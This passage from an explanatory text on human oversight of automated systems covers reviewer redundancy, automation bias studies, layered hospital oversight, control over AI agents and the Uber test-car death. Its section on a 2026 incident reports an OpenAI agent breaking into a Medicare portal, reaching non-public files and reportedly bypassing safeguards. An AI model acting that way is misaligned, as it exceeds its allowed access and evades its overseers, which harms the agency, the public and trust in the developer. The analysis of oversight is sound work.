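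joint miss rate ≈ s × m + ((1 − s) × m)ⁿ

Extra reviewers reduce only the second term. A fourth radiologist would lower the rate from 2.05 to 2.00 per cent, and even 100 radiologists could not lower it below 2 per cent.

Radiologists who know that two colleagues will read the same scan may read it less carefully. If each of the three misses 20 per cent of abnormalities, and half of those misses have a cause common to all three, then all three will miss about 10 per cent (0.1 + 0.1³), which is no better than one reading by a careful radiologist who misses 10 per cent.

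These figures are invented, and the formula treats every miss as either wholly shared or wholly independent. Real misses also overlap because some bleeds are harder to see than others. Suppose half the bleeds are obvious and nobody misses them, while each radiologist misses 20 per cent of the rest. Each still misses 10 per cent overall, but 0.4 per cent of bleeds get past all three, instead of 0.1 per cent, even though none of them has become less careful.

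More reviewers can also mean more false alarms. If each radiologist wrongly reports a bleed in 5 per cent of healthy patients, and all errors are independent, 10,000 scans give these results:

| The hospital acts if a bleed is reported by | Missed, out of 100 bleeds | False alarms, out of 9,900 healthy patients |
|---|---|---|
| The only radiologist | 10 | 495 |
| Any one of three | 0.1 | 1,412 |
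| At least two of three | 2.8 | 72 |

The best rule depends on the consequences of a false alarm. The hospital might accept 1,412 false alarms if each leads only to a second scan, but not if each leads to an operation.

### What happens when people share the watching

In social loafing, people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes a 1989 experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. They made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

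Skitka then tested whether a second person helps to catch a machine's errors. In a simple flight simulator, 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone followed a moving target, watched gauges and pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map. An automated aid announced most of these events, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

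On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crew size made no significant difference to either number. This is surprising, because if two people each missed 31 per cent of events (1.85 of six) independently, they would both miss only about 0.6 of the six. A difference that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews of each size.

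The second student in each pair also had to do 75 multiplication problems and could not press the buttons. The results do not show whether these students watched less carefully, missed the same events as their partners, or noticed something and kept quiet. The published version is *Automation bias and errors* (2000). In a parallel NASA experiment, two-person crews of pilots made the same kinds of error, but there were no lone pilots for comparison.

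The extra overseer can also be a machine. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 80 students, those with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for those without one. But the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 89 out of 100 compared with 84.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. Every defect was marked in the first three-quarters of the session, but five in the last quarter were not. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and students working with the robot found 3.3.

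One group spent as much time searching as the other, uncovered as much of each board and reported trying as hard. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the people working with the robot paid less attention to the boards. The evidence is modest, because the reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, just above the usual threshold.

Even if the effect is real, the robot was well worth using. Students working alone missed about a fifth of the 96 defects, or roughly 19. The robot missed only five, and its partners missed about 1.7 of those five. They would have missed about 0.8 if they had been as attentive as the students working alone. So, provided that the robot's partners left its correct marks in place, they missed about 17 fewer defects than students working alone, even with about one extra miss from reduced attention.

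Cymek and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments. In Cymek and Manzey's, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often, and missed more defects than people who worked alone. This is clearer evidence of reduced effort than the circuit board results. In Onnasch and Panayotidis's, people filled gift bags with cotton balls. They worked as fast and as accurately with a human or robot partner as they did alone, although those with a robot tended to report less effort. The task didn't involve checking anyone else's work, so it provides little evidence about oversight.

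None of these experiments closely resembles an overseer's daily work. About a quarter of the circuit-board images had a defect, and the session lasted about 90 minutes. A radiologist or a missile crew may watch for months before the machine makes a serious mistake, which probably makes it harder to stay alert. But professionals have training and a reputation to protect, and they know that a miss could kill someone. The experiments give reason to expect some loss of attention, but they can't establish how often overseers in a real hospital would miss mistakes.

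### What makes a second check worth having

According to Yellman (2006), safeguards can fail together because one failure causes another or because something outside causes both. For example, a radiologist may miss a bleed because they accept a colleague's mistaken report of "no bleed" without looking properly. Both radiologists may also miss it because the patient moved during the scan and blurred the image.

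The hospital can prevent much of the first kind by hiding the first answer from the second reader. This takes more time, since the second reader has to search the whole scan. With software, a compromise is to show the radiologist the software's marks only after the radiologist has given an opinion. The radiologist then has to search without help, and the hospital still benefits from whatever the software finds.

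Hiding the first answer from the second checker doesn't help if both rely on the same blurred image. The second check needs different information or a different method, such as another scan or a neurologist's examination of the patient. Before the Überlingen collision, controllers in Karlsruhe saw a warning that maintenance had disabled in Zurich. A second program trained on the same scans as the first would be a weaker check because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

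People also have to use the other information. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed more than half of the wrong instructions. Telling them that they must check the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying "Verify" beside each one. Students who received an explanation of the errors people tend to make with such aids followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after the usual training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

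Giving each overseer a separate duty may reduce loafing. According to a 1993 review that Cymek and colleagues cite, people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner performs well and when their own work duplicates someone else's. The hospital could make one radiologist responsible for finding bleeds and another for confirming that the image is clear enough to read, and record each answer under the radiologist's name. But if the duties don't overlap at all, each kind of error gets only one check, so dangerous errors warrant some duplication even if it causes some loafing.

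### When more guards could mean less security

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could make the facilities less secure. Redundancy here means having more people or parts than a task needs, so that the task can still be done if some fail.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains Sagan's reasons. An extra part can introduce a fault that destroys the whole system. For example, a second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first stops, but it could also catch fire. Similarly, a new guard may secretly work for the attackers. Guards may also shirk because they expect others to act. Managers who feel safer may take more risks, for instance by opening more dangerous facilities, which then need more protection.

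Ghaffarzadegan built these mechanisms into a computer simulation. When attackers could infiltrate, adding guards reduced security, mainly because managers' capacity to supervise the guards did not grow with their number. Shirking alone wasted effort but did not cause added guards to reduce security. This result depends on the assumption that no guard drops below 55 per cent of full effectiveness, so enough extra guards always make up for the shirking. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short mathematical paper, uses a different model and reaches the opposite conclusion, that a larger team can be less reliable when its members rely on one another's efforts.

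Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed how much depends on such assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with versions in which each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 or 5 per cent of its current value. If any one effective guard can stop an attack, the force's chances of doing so are:

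| Guards | Each added guard takes off 15 points | Each takes off 15 per cent | Each takes off 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under the first assumption, nobody should hire a third guard, while under the last, even a fifth is useful. Bunn found the first assumption implausible because many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, and pointed out that no public data showed how strong the effect is.

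More guards can also make each one more effective. Some American guards said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned, so reinforcements might persuade them to stay. A larger force can require two people to be present for all critical tasks, which makes it harder for one traitor to cause a disaster. But Bunn also added to Sagan's worries, noting that guards may be tired if managers get the extra cover through overtime, and that hurried recruitment can mean weaker background checks. Interviews suggested that both had happened at some American plants after 2001.

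Defenders of redundancy can point to organisations that depend on it and have good safety records. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, where many people watch over the same dangerous work. They found the daily work much more flexible than they had expected from the steep hierarchy. Researchers who study such organisations count redundancy among their typical features, along with continuous training, constant concern about failure and a widely shared sense of responsibility. If that is right, managers can reduce the risk of shirking.

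These cases show that redundancy and safety can go together, but researchers chose the organisations for their good records, and others with the same features may have failed. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies covered particular units, such as flight operations, and not whole organisations. An overseer's post can also outlive its purpose, like a step in a gun drill that the same work describes. Nobody could explain the step until a veteran of the First World War recognised that the man performing it was meant to be holding the horses.

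Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to test an extra layer of oversight before relying on it, but not a general case against having one. Bunn proposed testing security with mock break-ins designed by people independent of the guard force. But the guards know when such an exercise is taking place, so they will probably shirk less than on an ordinary night.

### How the parts fit together in a hospital

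In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a way to plan oversight so that each person contributes to it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, a third radiologist who catches nothing the first two missed adds no effective oversight.

Their framework separates the task from the oversight of the task. In their radiology example, the task is to find bleeding and other urgent problems in head scans. Software highlights suspicious areas and gives a probability, and a radiologist interprets the scan and signs the report. Oversight then takes place at three levels:

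| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Catch errors in one patient's results | Find patterns of error across many patients | Enforce regulations and contracts |
| Tools | Highlighted areas and confidence scores | Dashboards, audit logs and incident reports | Audit trails, certification records and reports of harm |
| Staff | The reporting radiologist | Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers | Regulators, compliance officers and accreditation bodies |
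| Organisation | Reporting standards, with heavy workloads and interruptions | Scheduled reviews and safety boards, with dependence on the vendor | Device regulation and mandatory incident reporting |
| Possible action | Override the software or get a second opinion | Retrain, restrict or suspend the software | Order retraining or withdraw certification |

These levels have different information, methods and duties, so they should share fewer misses than three radiologists reading the same scan. Suppose the software normally misses 5 per cent of bleeds but misses 12 per cent on a new scanner. A radiologist who sees ten bleeds a month on that scanner would expect about one miss, when none or one is normal, and could easily put it down to chance. A safety team that reviews 400 bleeds a year could see 48 misses instead of 20.

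One person can also have roles at more than one level. The radiologist uses the software, oversees it for each patient and reports recurring errors to the safety team. Gaube and colleagues say each overseer needs much the same things as any controller, such as good information and the authority and time to act.

The team tried its planning template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and radiology. In the hiring case, the template showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is a useful result for a planning exercise, but team members filled in the templates themselves and did not measure whether doing so reduced harm.

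The levels also depend on one another, so they can still miss the same errors. The safety team learns of many of the software's errors only when radiologists correct them. If the software misses 20 bleeds in a normal year and radiologists catch 90 per cent of them, they make 18 corrections and miss two. If the software misses 48 and the radiologists have relaxed and catch only 40 per cent, they make about 19 corrections. The team's dashboard would look almost the same, but 29 patients would have an undetected bleed instead of two.

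The safety team needs information that does not depend on the radiologists' corrections to tell these two years apart. It could slip 50 old scans into the normal workload, each with a confirmed bleed that the software had missed, and withdraw them before anyone acted on the reports. Attentive radiologists would find about 45 of the bleeds, while those who had come to rely on the software would find about 20.

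## Control over AI agents by developers, businesses and users

An AI agent that buys a hospital's supplies places the orders itself, whereas software that marks possible bleeds on a head scan leaves the treatment to people. Several organisations have influenced each of the agent's orders before anyone at the hospital sees it.

### One order of gloves

Suppose a ward manager types that she needs 100 boxes of gloves by Friday. The agent checks the stock records, compares the catalogues of approved suppliers, places an order and reports back. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, divide such an agent into three parts. A large language model plans the steps. A "harness" turns the model's output into actions, feeds the results back and may pause for a person's approval. A "scaffold" connects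 the model to tools, such as a catalogue or a payment system. Different companies can supply these parts, so control over the order might divide like this:

| Party | Can see | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own tests, and any usage records its contract lets it keep | The model's general behaviour, for all customers at once | All use of the model, but not one order |
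| Hospital purchasing office | The agent's log and the hospital's spending | Instructions, approved suppliers and spending limits | The agent's access and the payment |
| Ward manager | Her request and the agent's report | The goal and the quantity | The order, if she reads the report in time |
| Supplier | The orders it receives | Its catalogue and ordering rules | The delivery, until the lorry leaves |
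| Patients and other hospitals | Only the effects, such as an empty shelf | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |

Now suppose the supplier starts listing gloves by the case of ten boxes instead of by the box. The agent misses the change and orders 100 cases instead of 100 boxes. At £4 a box, the order costs £4,000 instead of £400. The purchasing office has set a limit of £5,000 per order, so the order goes through. If the ward manager had asked for 200 boxes, the same mistake would have cost £8,000 and the limit would have blocked the order.

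The supplier knows that the unit has changed but not how many gloves the ward needs, while the ward manager knows how many she needs but sees "100 units ordered" in the report, which looks right. Neither has enough information to notice the mistake. The purchasing office could require approval for any order far above a ward's usual quantity, and the developer could train the model to check units more carefully. But an update to the model can also change how the agent follows the hospital's instructions, even though the hospital hasn't changed them.

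### How programmers oversee their agents

Programmers adopted agents early, and some of the first evidence of how users exercise their share of control comes from them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), one of the researchers interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Sixteen of them used agents several times a week, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, because developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential work. The researchers asked what the developers did before, during and after an agent's run, sorted the answers into themes, and found four forms of oversight.

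Before giving an agent a task, developers limited what it could do by writing standing instructions, ruling out certain code libraries or listing things it must never delete. Some spent a long time on this, while others kept the default settings. Several felt they had little control over how the agent worked, and some did not know what happened to the data they gave it. One had not set up the agent and assumed that another team had chosen the model.

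Developers also planned with the agent. They drafted and corrected a plan, split large jobs into pieces that they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves. They found it hard to judge how much detail the agent needed and to put it into words. One developer gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent may write a program that stops at T but has no setting for the length of the break, which a person would have known to include.

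The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Those who looked at the logs mostly skimmed them, or became suspicious when a run took unusually long. Agents' stated reasons were unreliable, and one developer estimated that they were wrong 10 per cent of the time but always sounded confident. Correcting an agent midway was also unreliable, and another developer had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

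Most of the discussion was about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, when developers read the changed code and ran tests. Code they had not written took them a long time to understand. They also had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. One developer read and approved every line of serious work, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

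To save time, many relied on shortcuts. They took a good plan as evidence that the agent had followed it, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. When the material was unfamiliar, some trusted the agent because they could not judge its work. One developer gave two agents the same task and was more confident when they agreed. As with the radiologists, this agreement is worth less if both agents tend to make the same mistakes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. That seems fair for a prototype, but it is harder to accept when the agent has also written the tests, since one misunderstanding of the task can then cause errors in both the code and the test that should catch them.

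The four forms partly reflect the interview questions, which already divided the work into before, during and after. The finding about monitoring is probably the most dated, because these developers gave their agents small, quick tasks and had little to watch, whereas agents can now work alone for much longer. The 17 interviews also cannot show how often people approve, interrupt or stop an agent. Researchers could count these events in software logs, but a user who rarely interrupts may have planned well or may not be paying attention.

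The ward manager can't check an agent's work as easily as the programmers can, since she has no test to run on an order of gloves before the boxes arrive. Reid and colleagues point out that software is an exception among the tasks people give to agents, because programs can check the results automatically and errors surface quickly.

### Setting the terms in advance

If people seldom watch an agent work, the limits they set beforehand matter more. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) build a philosophical account on this idea in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. They start from the dilemma that an agent handling dozens of messages an hour saves little time if a person approves each one, but periodic checks on overall patterns are too coarse and may come too late. In their main example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence and declines meetings for her. Each refusal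 has a good reason, yet over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students, whom she has a duty to supervise.

Her duty to the students is a distant reason in the sense of the proximity scale for cars, like a driver's wish to get home safely. A new employee would pick up such reasons through training and conversation, but people cannot rely on an agent to do so. Baum and colleagues therefore want the person in charge, the principal, to write them into a "normative agenda". For the hospital's purchasing manager, its four kinds of content might be:

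- purposes, such as making sure that no ward runs out of supplies;
- boundaries, such as the approved suppliers and the £5,000 limit;
- considerations for cases that the rules do not settle, such as putting patients' safety before price;
- triggers for handing a decision back to a person, such as an unfamiliar product.

The agent then works by itself. Later, the principal reviews many of its actions and revises the agenda, so each round makes explicit something she had left unsaid. This requires software that can represent reasons with exceptions, keep records she can read, and apply her revisions quickly. Where software can't do this, Baum and colleagues would postpone the use of high-risk agents instead of lowering the standard.

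Suppose a fire that nobody at the hospital had foreseen then closes a saline factory. The hospital uses 100 bags a day, and the agent keeps enough in stock or on order to cover the delivery time plus ten days. That is 1,200 bags when delivery takes two days, but 3,000 after the fire, when it takes 20. Within a week the agent orders the extra 1,800 bags on top of the usual 700, in batches that each cost far less than £5,000. The distributor runs out, and a clinic across town cancels operations.

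Every order complied with the agenda, and someone approving them one at a time would probably have passed them all. A trigger could have caught the problem without mentioning fires. If the agent had to consult a person before a week's orders exceeded twice the usual quantity, it would have stopped at 1,400 bags instead of 2,500. Baum and colleagues include general triggers like this for novel situations and for drift across many actions. These triggers catch only problems that affect what they measure. If the agent had switched to cheaper bags that did not fit the wards' pumps, a trigger based on quantity would have missed the change.

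Baum and colleagues also hold that the principal must answer for any harm that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She owes people an explanation, and they can blame her only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. The philosopher Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for what they had an opportunity to respond to, and nobody has that opportunity with an unforeseeable harm. Kiener replies that the principal had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm.

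The reply works well for the hospital's own patients, since the purchasing manager clearly has to protect them from shortages, but it is weaker for the clinic's patients. Baum and colleagues allow a principal to answer that a harm lay outside her role, and the purchasing manager could say that about another institution's operations. Whether she owes the clinic more depends on how broadly people define her job, and she is likely to define it narrowly in an agenda she writes herself.

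The account also requires a lot of her time, since she has to read records regularly and keep revising. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that agendas and inspections can end up satisfying a regulator without changing what the agent does. The developers in the interviews skimmed logs and kept default settings, which suggests that this is a serious risk.

### When other organisations have agents too

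The clinic may also have an agent that orders from the same distributor. Baum and colleagues leave out cases with several principals, but these are the main subject of Reid and colleagues' framework. It has three tiers, which depend on how much common governance the agents have:

- Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as when a hospital's stock agent sends requests to its ordering agent.
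- Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as on a purchasing platform that hospitals and suppliers share.
- In open environments, agents deal with one another over public infrastructure and no central authority governs them, as when a hospital's agent buys from any seller online.

Ordinary organisational practices are most effective in the first tier, where one organisation has access to the whole system. The hospital can set permissions and spending limits for its agents, record what they do, and suspend any of them, much as it would with staff. Reid and colleagues caution, however, that governing even a single agent is not a solved problem.

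Hospitals have always bought from companies they do not control. They manage this with contracts, credit limits, delivery terms and a phone call when an order looks odd. Much of this still works when agents place the orders, but the parts that relied on people being slow, making different mistakes from one another and being easy to identify do not.

Speed matters most when agents react to one another. Suppose each hospital's agent raises its order by a fifth whenever the distributor's stock falls, which makes the stock fall further. After ten rounds, the orders are about six times as large. Agents that check the stock every minute would reach that level in ten minutes. Clerks who order once a week would take ten weeks, and one of them would probably call the distributor during that time.

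When organisations use copies of the same AI model, its flaws can make them all fail together, even if the average number of errors stays the same. Suppose 20 hospitals each have a 5 per cent chance of misreading a new catalogue. If a clerk at each hospital reads it independently, an average of one hospital will get it wrong, and the distributor can cope with the mistake. If all 20 hospitals use the same model and it reads the catalogue the same way each time, the average is still one, but there is a 5 per cent chance that all 20 will get it wrong together and a 95 per cent chance that none will.

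Identity is also harder to establish. A distributor that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent needs to know whose agent it is and whether that organisation authorised the purchase. A clerk could call the hospital on a known number, but this would be impractical for thousands of small orders an hour. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still have to fill.

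Finally, nobody sees the whole system. Each hospital sees only its own orders. The distributor sees all the orders it receives, but not ward stock or the orders at other distributors. Neither can tell when the agents have made a shortage worse by stocking up. The controllers at Überlingen had a similar problem, because each acted on information that the others lacked.

Members of a shared platform can respond, for example, by publishing total orders or capping each buyer's share when stocks are low. In an open environment, no one has the authority to impose a cap, so the remedies depend on public infrastructure and collective action. Reid and colleagues offer a framework that helps identify who could act in each tier. They acknowledge gaps in the evidence, and the framework does not establish how often these failures occur.

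### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

An agent can also affect an organisation that has no dealings with it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare statistics website run by the agency Services Australia. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had developed the model and was running the agent internally, so it had both the developer's and the business's share of control.

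The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. It then accessed public and non-public files on the Medicare portal, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

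| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach after a review of billions of past runs | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | OpenAI, since nobody at the agency had noticed the email |
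| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived | OpenAI and those staff |
| 15 September | The staff confirmed that the portal had a flaw | OpenAI and the agency |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security and AI safety bodies learned of the breach | Senior government |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it | The public |

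ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese dated the breach to 18 July, but the tabled documents date it to June. It also reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

OpenAI could have restricted or stopped the agent, but it discovered the breach up to 54 days too late. Services Australia could have closed the portal at any time, and later did, but it had no reason to until it read the email. For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of the flaw but could not repair it, and Services Australia, which could have, did not know about it. Anyone else who found the flaw in that time could have used it.

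It is less clear why the agent could go so far. According to Information Age, it lacked safeguards that are typical of OpenAI's public models. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) describes a model that bypassed safeguards during training. Both may be true, but the faults are different. In Baum and colleagues' terms, missing limits would be a failure to specify what the agent may do, while bypassed limits would be a failure to make it comply. A better written agenda helps only with the first. The case was also easier to foresee than the saline shortage, since "do not break into websites" is an obvious limit for any research task.

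The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate, but called the company's cooperation since then constructive. It also criticised the government, whose well-tested procedures for malicious attacks did not suit this kind of incident. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they did not consider its wider implications early on.

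Of the roughly 92 days between the breach and the notice to the prime minister's office, 83 passed before OpenAI sent its email, so the government's own delay was much shorter. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. A strict deadline running from the company's discovery could have removed most of the last 29 of those 83 days, but none of the days before OpenAI knew. Shortening that earlier period would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents more closely as they worked, or Services Australia to detect the intrusion itself.

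White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament in October and described new internal measures against rogue agents. By then the government had ordered its departments to review the security of outdated computer systems, which it could do without waiting for any AI company to tell it what an agent had done.

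## What control to expect of each actor

It would be unfair to blame Services Australia for the weeks when OpenAI knew of the flaw in the Medicare portal and the agency did not, although one can still ask why the agency had not noticed the intrusion itself. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti et al., 2021) proposes a rule for such judgements: people should be responsible only for tasks they have authority over, and should have authority only over tasks they can perform.

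### Responsibility, authority and ability

The rule is part of one of four properties that these researchers, most of them at Delft, derived from the tracking and tracing conditions. A system under meaningful human control should have all four:

- It has an explicit domain of use, which covers what it ought to do as well as what it can do. People may decide that some jobs lie outside it altogether.
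- Its people and machines have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. A driver who believes the car is in charge, in a car whose software leaves the driver in charge, is in danger.
- The people involved have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Each action of the machine leads back to identifiable human decisions, and the people who made them knew that they were responsible for the results.

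The last property is stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, because people have to log their decisions so that others can find them later. The rule about responsibility belongs to the property before it and comes from earlier work by Flemisch and others on how people and machines share control. It amounts to an ordering:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

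None of these has a unit, so the ordering is a shorthand that nobody can calculate with. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. A driver lacks the tools in a car without a steering wheel, and lacks the time in a car that warns of danger at the last second. Machines can also have ability and authority, but only people can have responsibility.

Used alone, the rule has two bad consequences. The first is that an organisation could reduce its responsibility by staying ignorant. A manager who never checks on the staff could claim to have been unable to prevent wrongdoing that he didn't know about. The test therefore has to be what people could have found out with reasonable effort. Tracing similarly bases the drunk driver's responsibility on her earlier choice to drink.

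The rule also limits how much responsibility each person has without guaranteeing that anyone has enough. If nobody can do much to control a machine, nobody has much responsibility for it, and a serious harm may leave a responsibility gap, in which no one seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible. The remedy is to give someone more ability to control the machine or to stop using it. Assigning the responsibility to whoever is nearest would break the rule.

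### Four questions for each actor

The rule becomes easier to apply as four questions. What could this person or organisation know? What could they change? Were they permitted to change it? Did they have time? For a typical automated system, the answers might be:

| Actor | Could know | Could change | Permitted to | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | What the display shows and what is in view | The present action, by stopping or correcting it | Usually, within the procedures | Seconds or minutes |
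| Commander or manager | Plans, staffing and operators' reports | Whether, where and with how many staff the system runs | Yes, within orders and budget | Hours or weeks |
| Designer | Test results and known weaknesses | Software, alarms and controls | Yes before release, but later perhaps only with the customer's consent | Months, but none during an emergency |
| Deploying organisation | Patterns across all its operators and machines | Training, rules, supervision and the choice of system | Yes, within the law and its contracts | Days or months |
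| Regulator | What it inspects and what companies have to report | Permits, standards and bans | Only as far as legislation allows | Usually months or years, but days for a suspension |

These answers suggest that an operator should watch and intervene when there is time, and that a designer should not rely on the operator when there isn't. A manager should arrange the work so that an ordinary person can do it, and the deploying organisation should check that people work that way. A regulator can't monitor each machine, but it can require evidence before it lets anyone use them in public.

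Each row can be reasonable on its own even if the arrangement as a whole is not. The F-16 pilot above the clouds knew little about the compound's current state. That is acceptable if someone else is watching the compound and can radio the pilot in time. If nobody is, control over the attack is inadequate, even though the pilot has done nothing wrong.

So the questions asked about each actor need to be asked again about each hazard. If a school bus arrived at the compound, who would know, who could stop the attack, who would be permitted to stop it, and would there be time? The answers may be different people, but those people have to be able to reach one another. At Überlingen, the controllers in Karlsruhe knew of the danger and the controller in Zurich had the authority to act, but they had no telephone connection.

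### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the automation failed. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Its investigators had the car's sensor data and video of the driver.

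The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when it detected Herzberg, and it had more than five seconds to respond:

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Had not yet detected anyone | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Was looking down |
| 5.2 | Changed this to an unknown, stationary object | Was looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Was looking down |
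| 2.6 | Changed to a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane | Was looking down |
| 1.5 | Changed to an unknown object partly in the way, and planned to steer around it | Was looking down |
| 1.2 | Changed to a bicycle in the car's path, found that it could no longer steer around it, and held back the brakes for a second | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking ahead |
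| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

#### The designers

The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time this happened to Herzberg, she was treated as a new object with no history of movement, so the software could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not allowed for people who cross outside a crosswalk, even though Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them and drivers told investigators that they encountered them routinely. The designers could therefore have learned of the hazard by asking others in the company.

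The one-second pause was also a design choice. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms might make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited a second to check the danger or let the driver take over. It gave her no signal that the second had begun. If it then calculated that braking within its limits could not prevent the collision, it only slowed gradually, although harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

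The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's automation was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for which command took priority if both systems gave one. The same kind of conflict arose at Überlingen between the air traffic controller and the collision-avoidance device. Uber resolved the conflict in its car by disabling Volvo's system, without giving its own system all of the abilities of Volvo's.

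Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors. However, in a British research centre's track test, the standard car also avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out a priority rule with Volvo so that both systems could run together. The technical problem was therefore solvable, and the designers had had time to solve it before testing on public roads.

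#### The safety driver

Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and had driven this route 73 times in automated mode. Uber banned phones. Yet while the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

The board concluded from the video and a streaming service's records that her personal phone had distracted her. Her lawyers disputed this, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023). They said the television programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If they were right, the distraction was work-related, but she was still not watching the road.

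Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in Vasquez's position to respond instantly. Her task was to watch the road, not to wait for the alert, which came a fifth of a second before the impact, too late to reasonably expect a response. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. So Vasquez could have seen the danger, and she had the means, the permission and just about enough time to act.

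She was also doing a job that people do badly, because attention tends to fade when automation seldom fails. A driver who has completed the same loop 73 times will struggle to believe that the next minute needs her full attention. The board called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. That makes her lapse more predictable, but she still broke a clear rule against phone use.

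#### The company and the state

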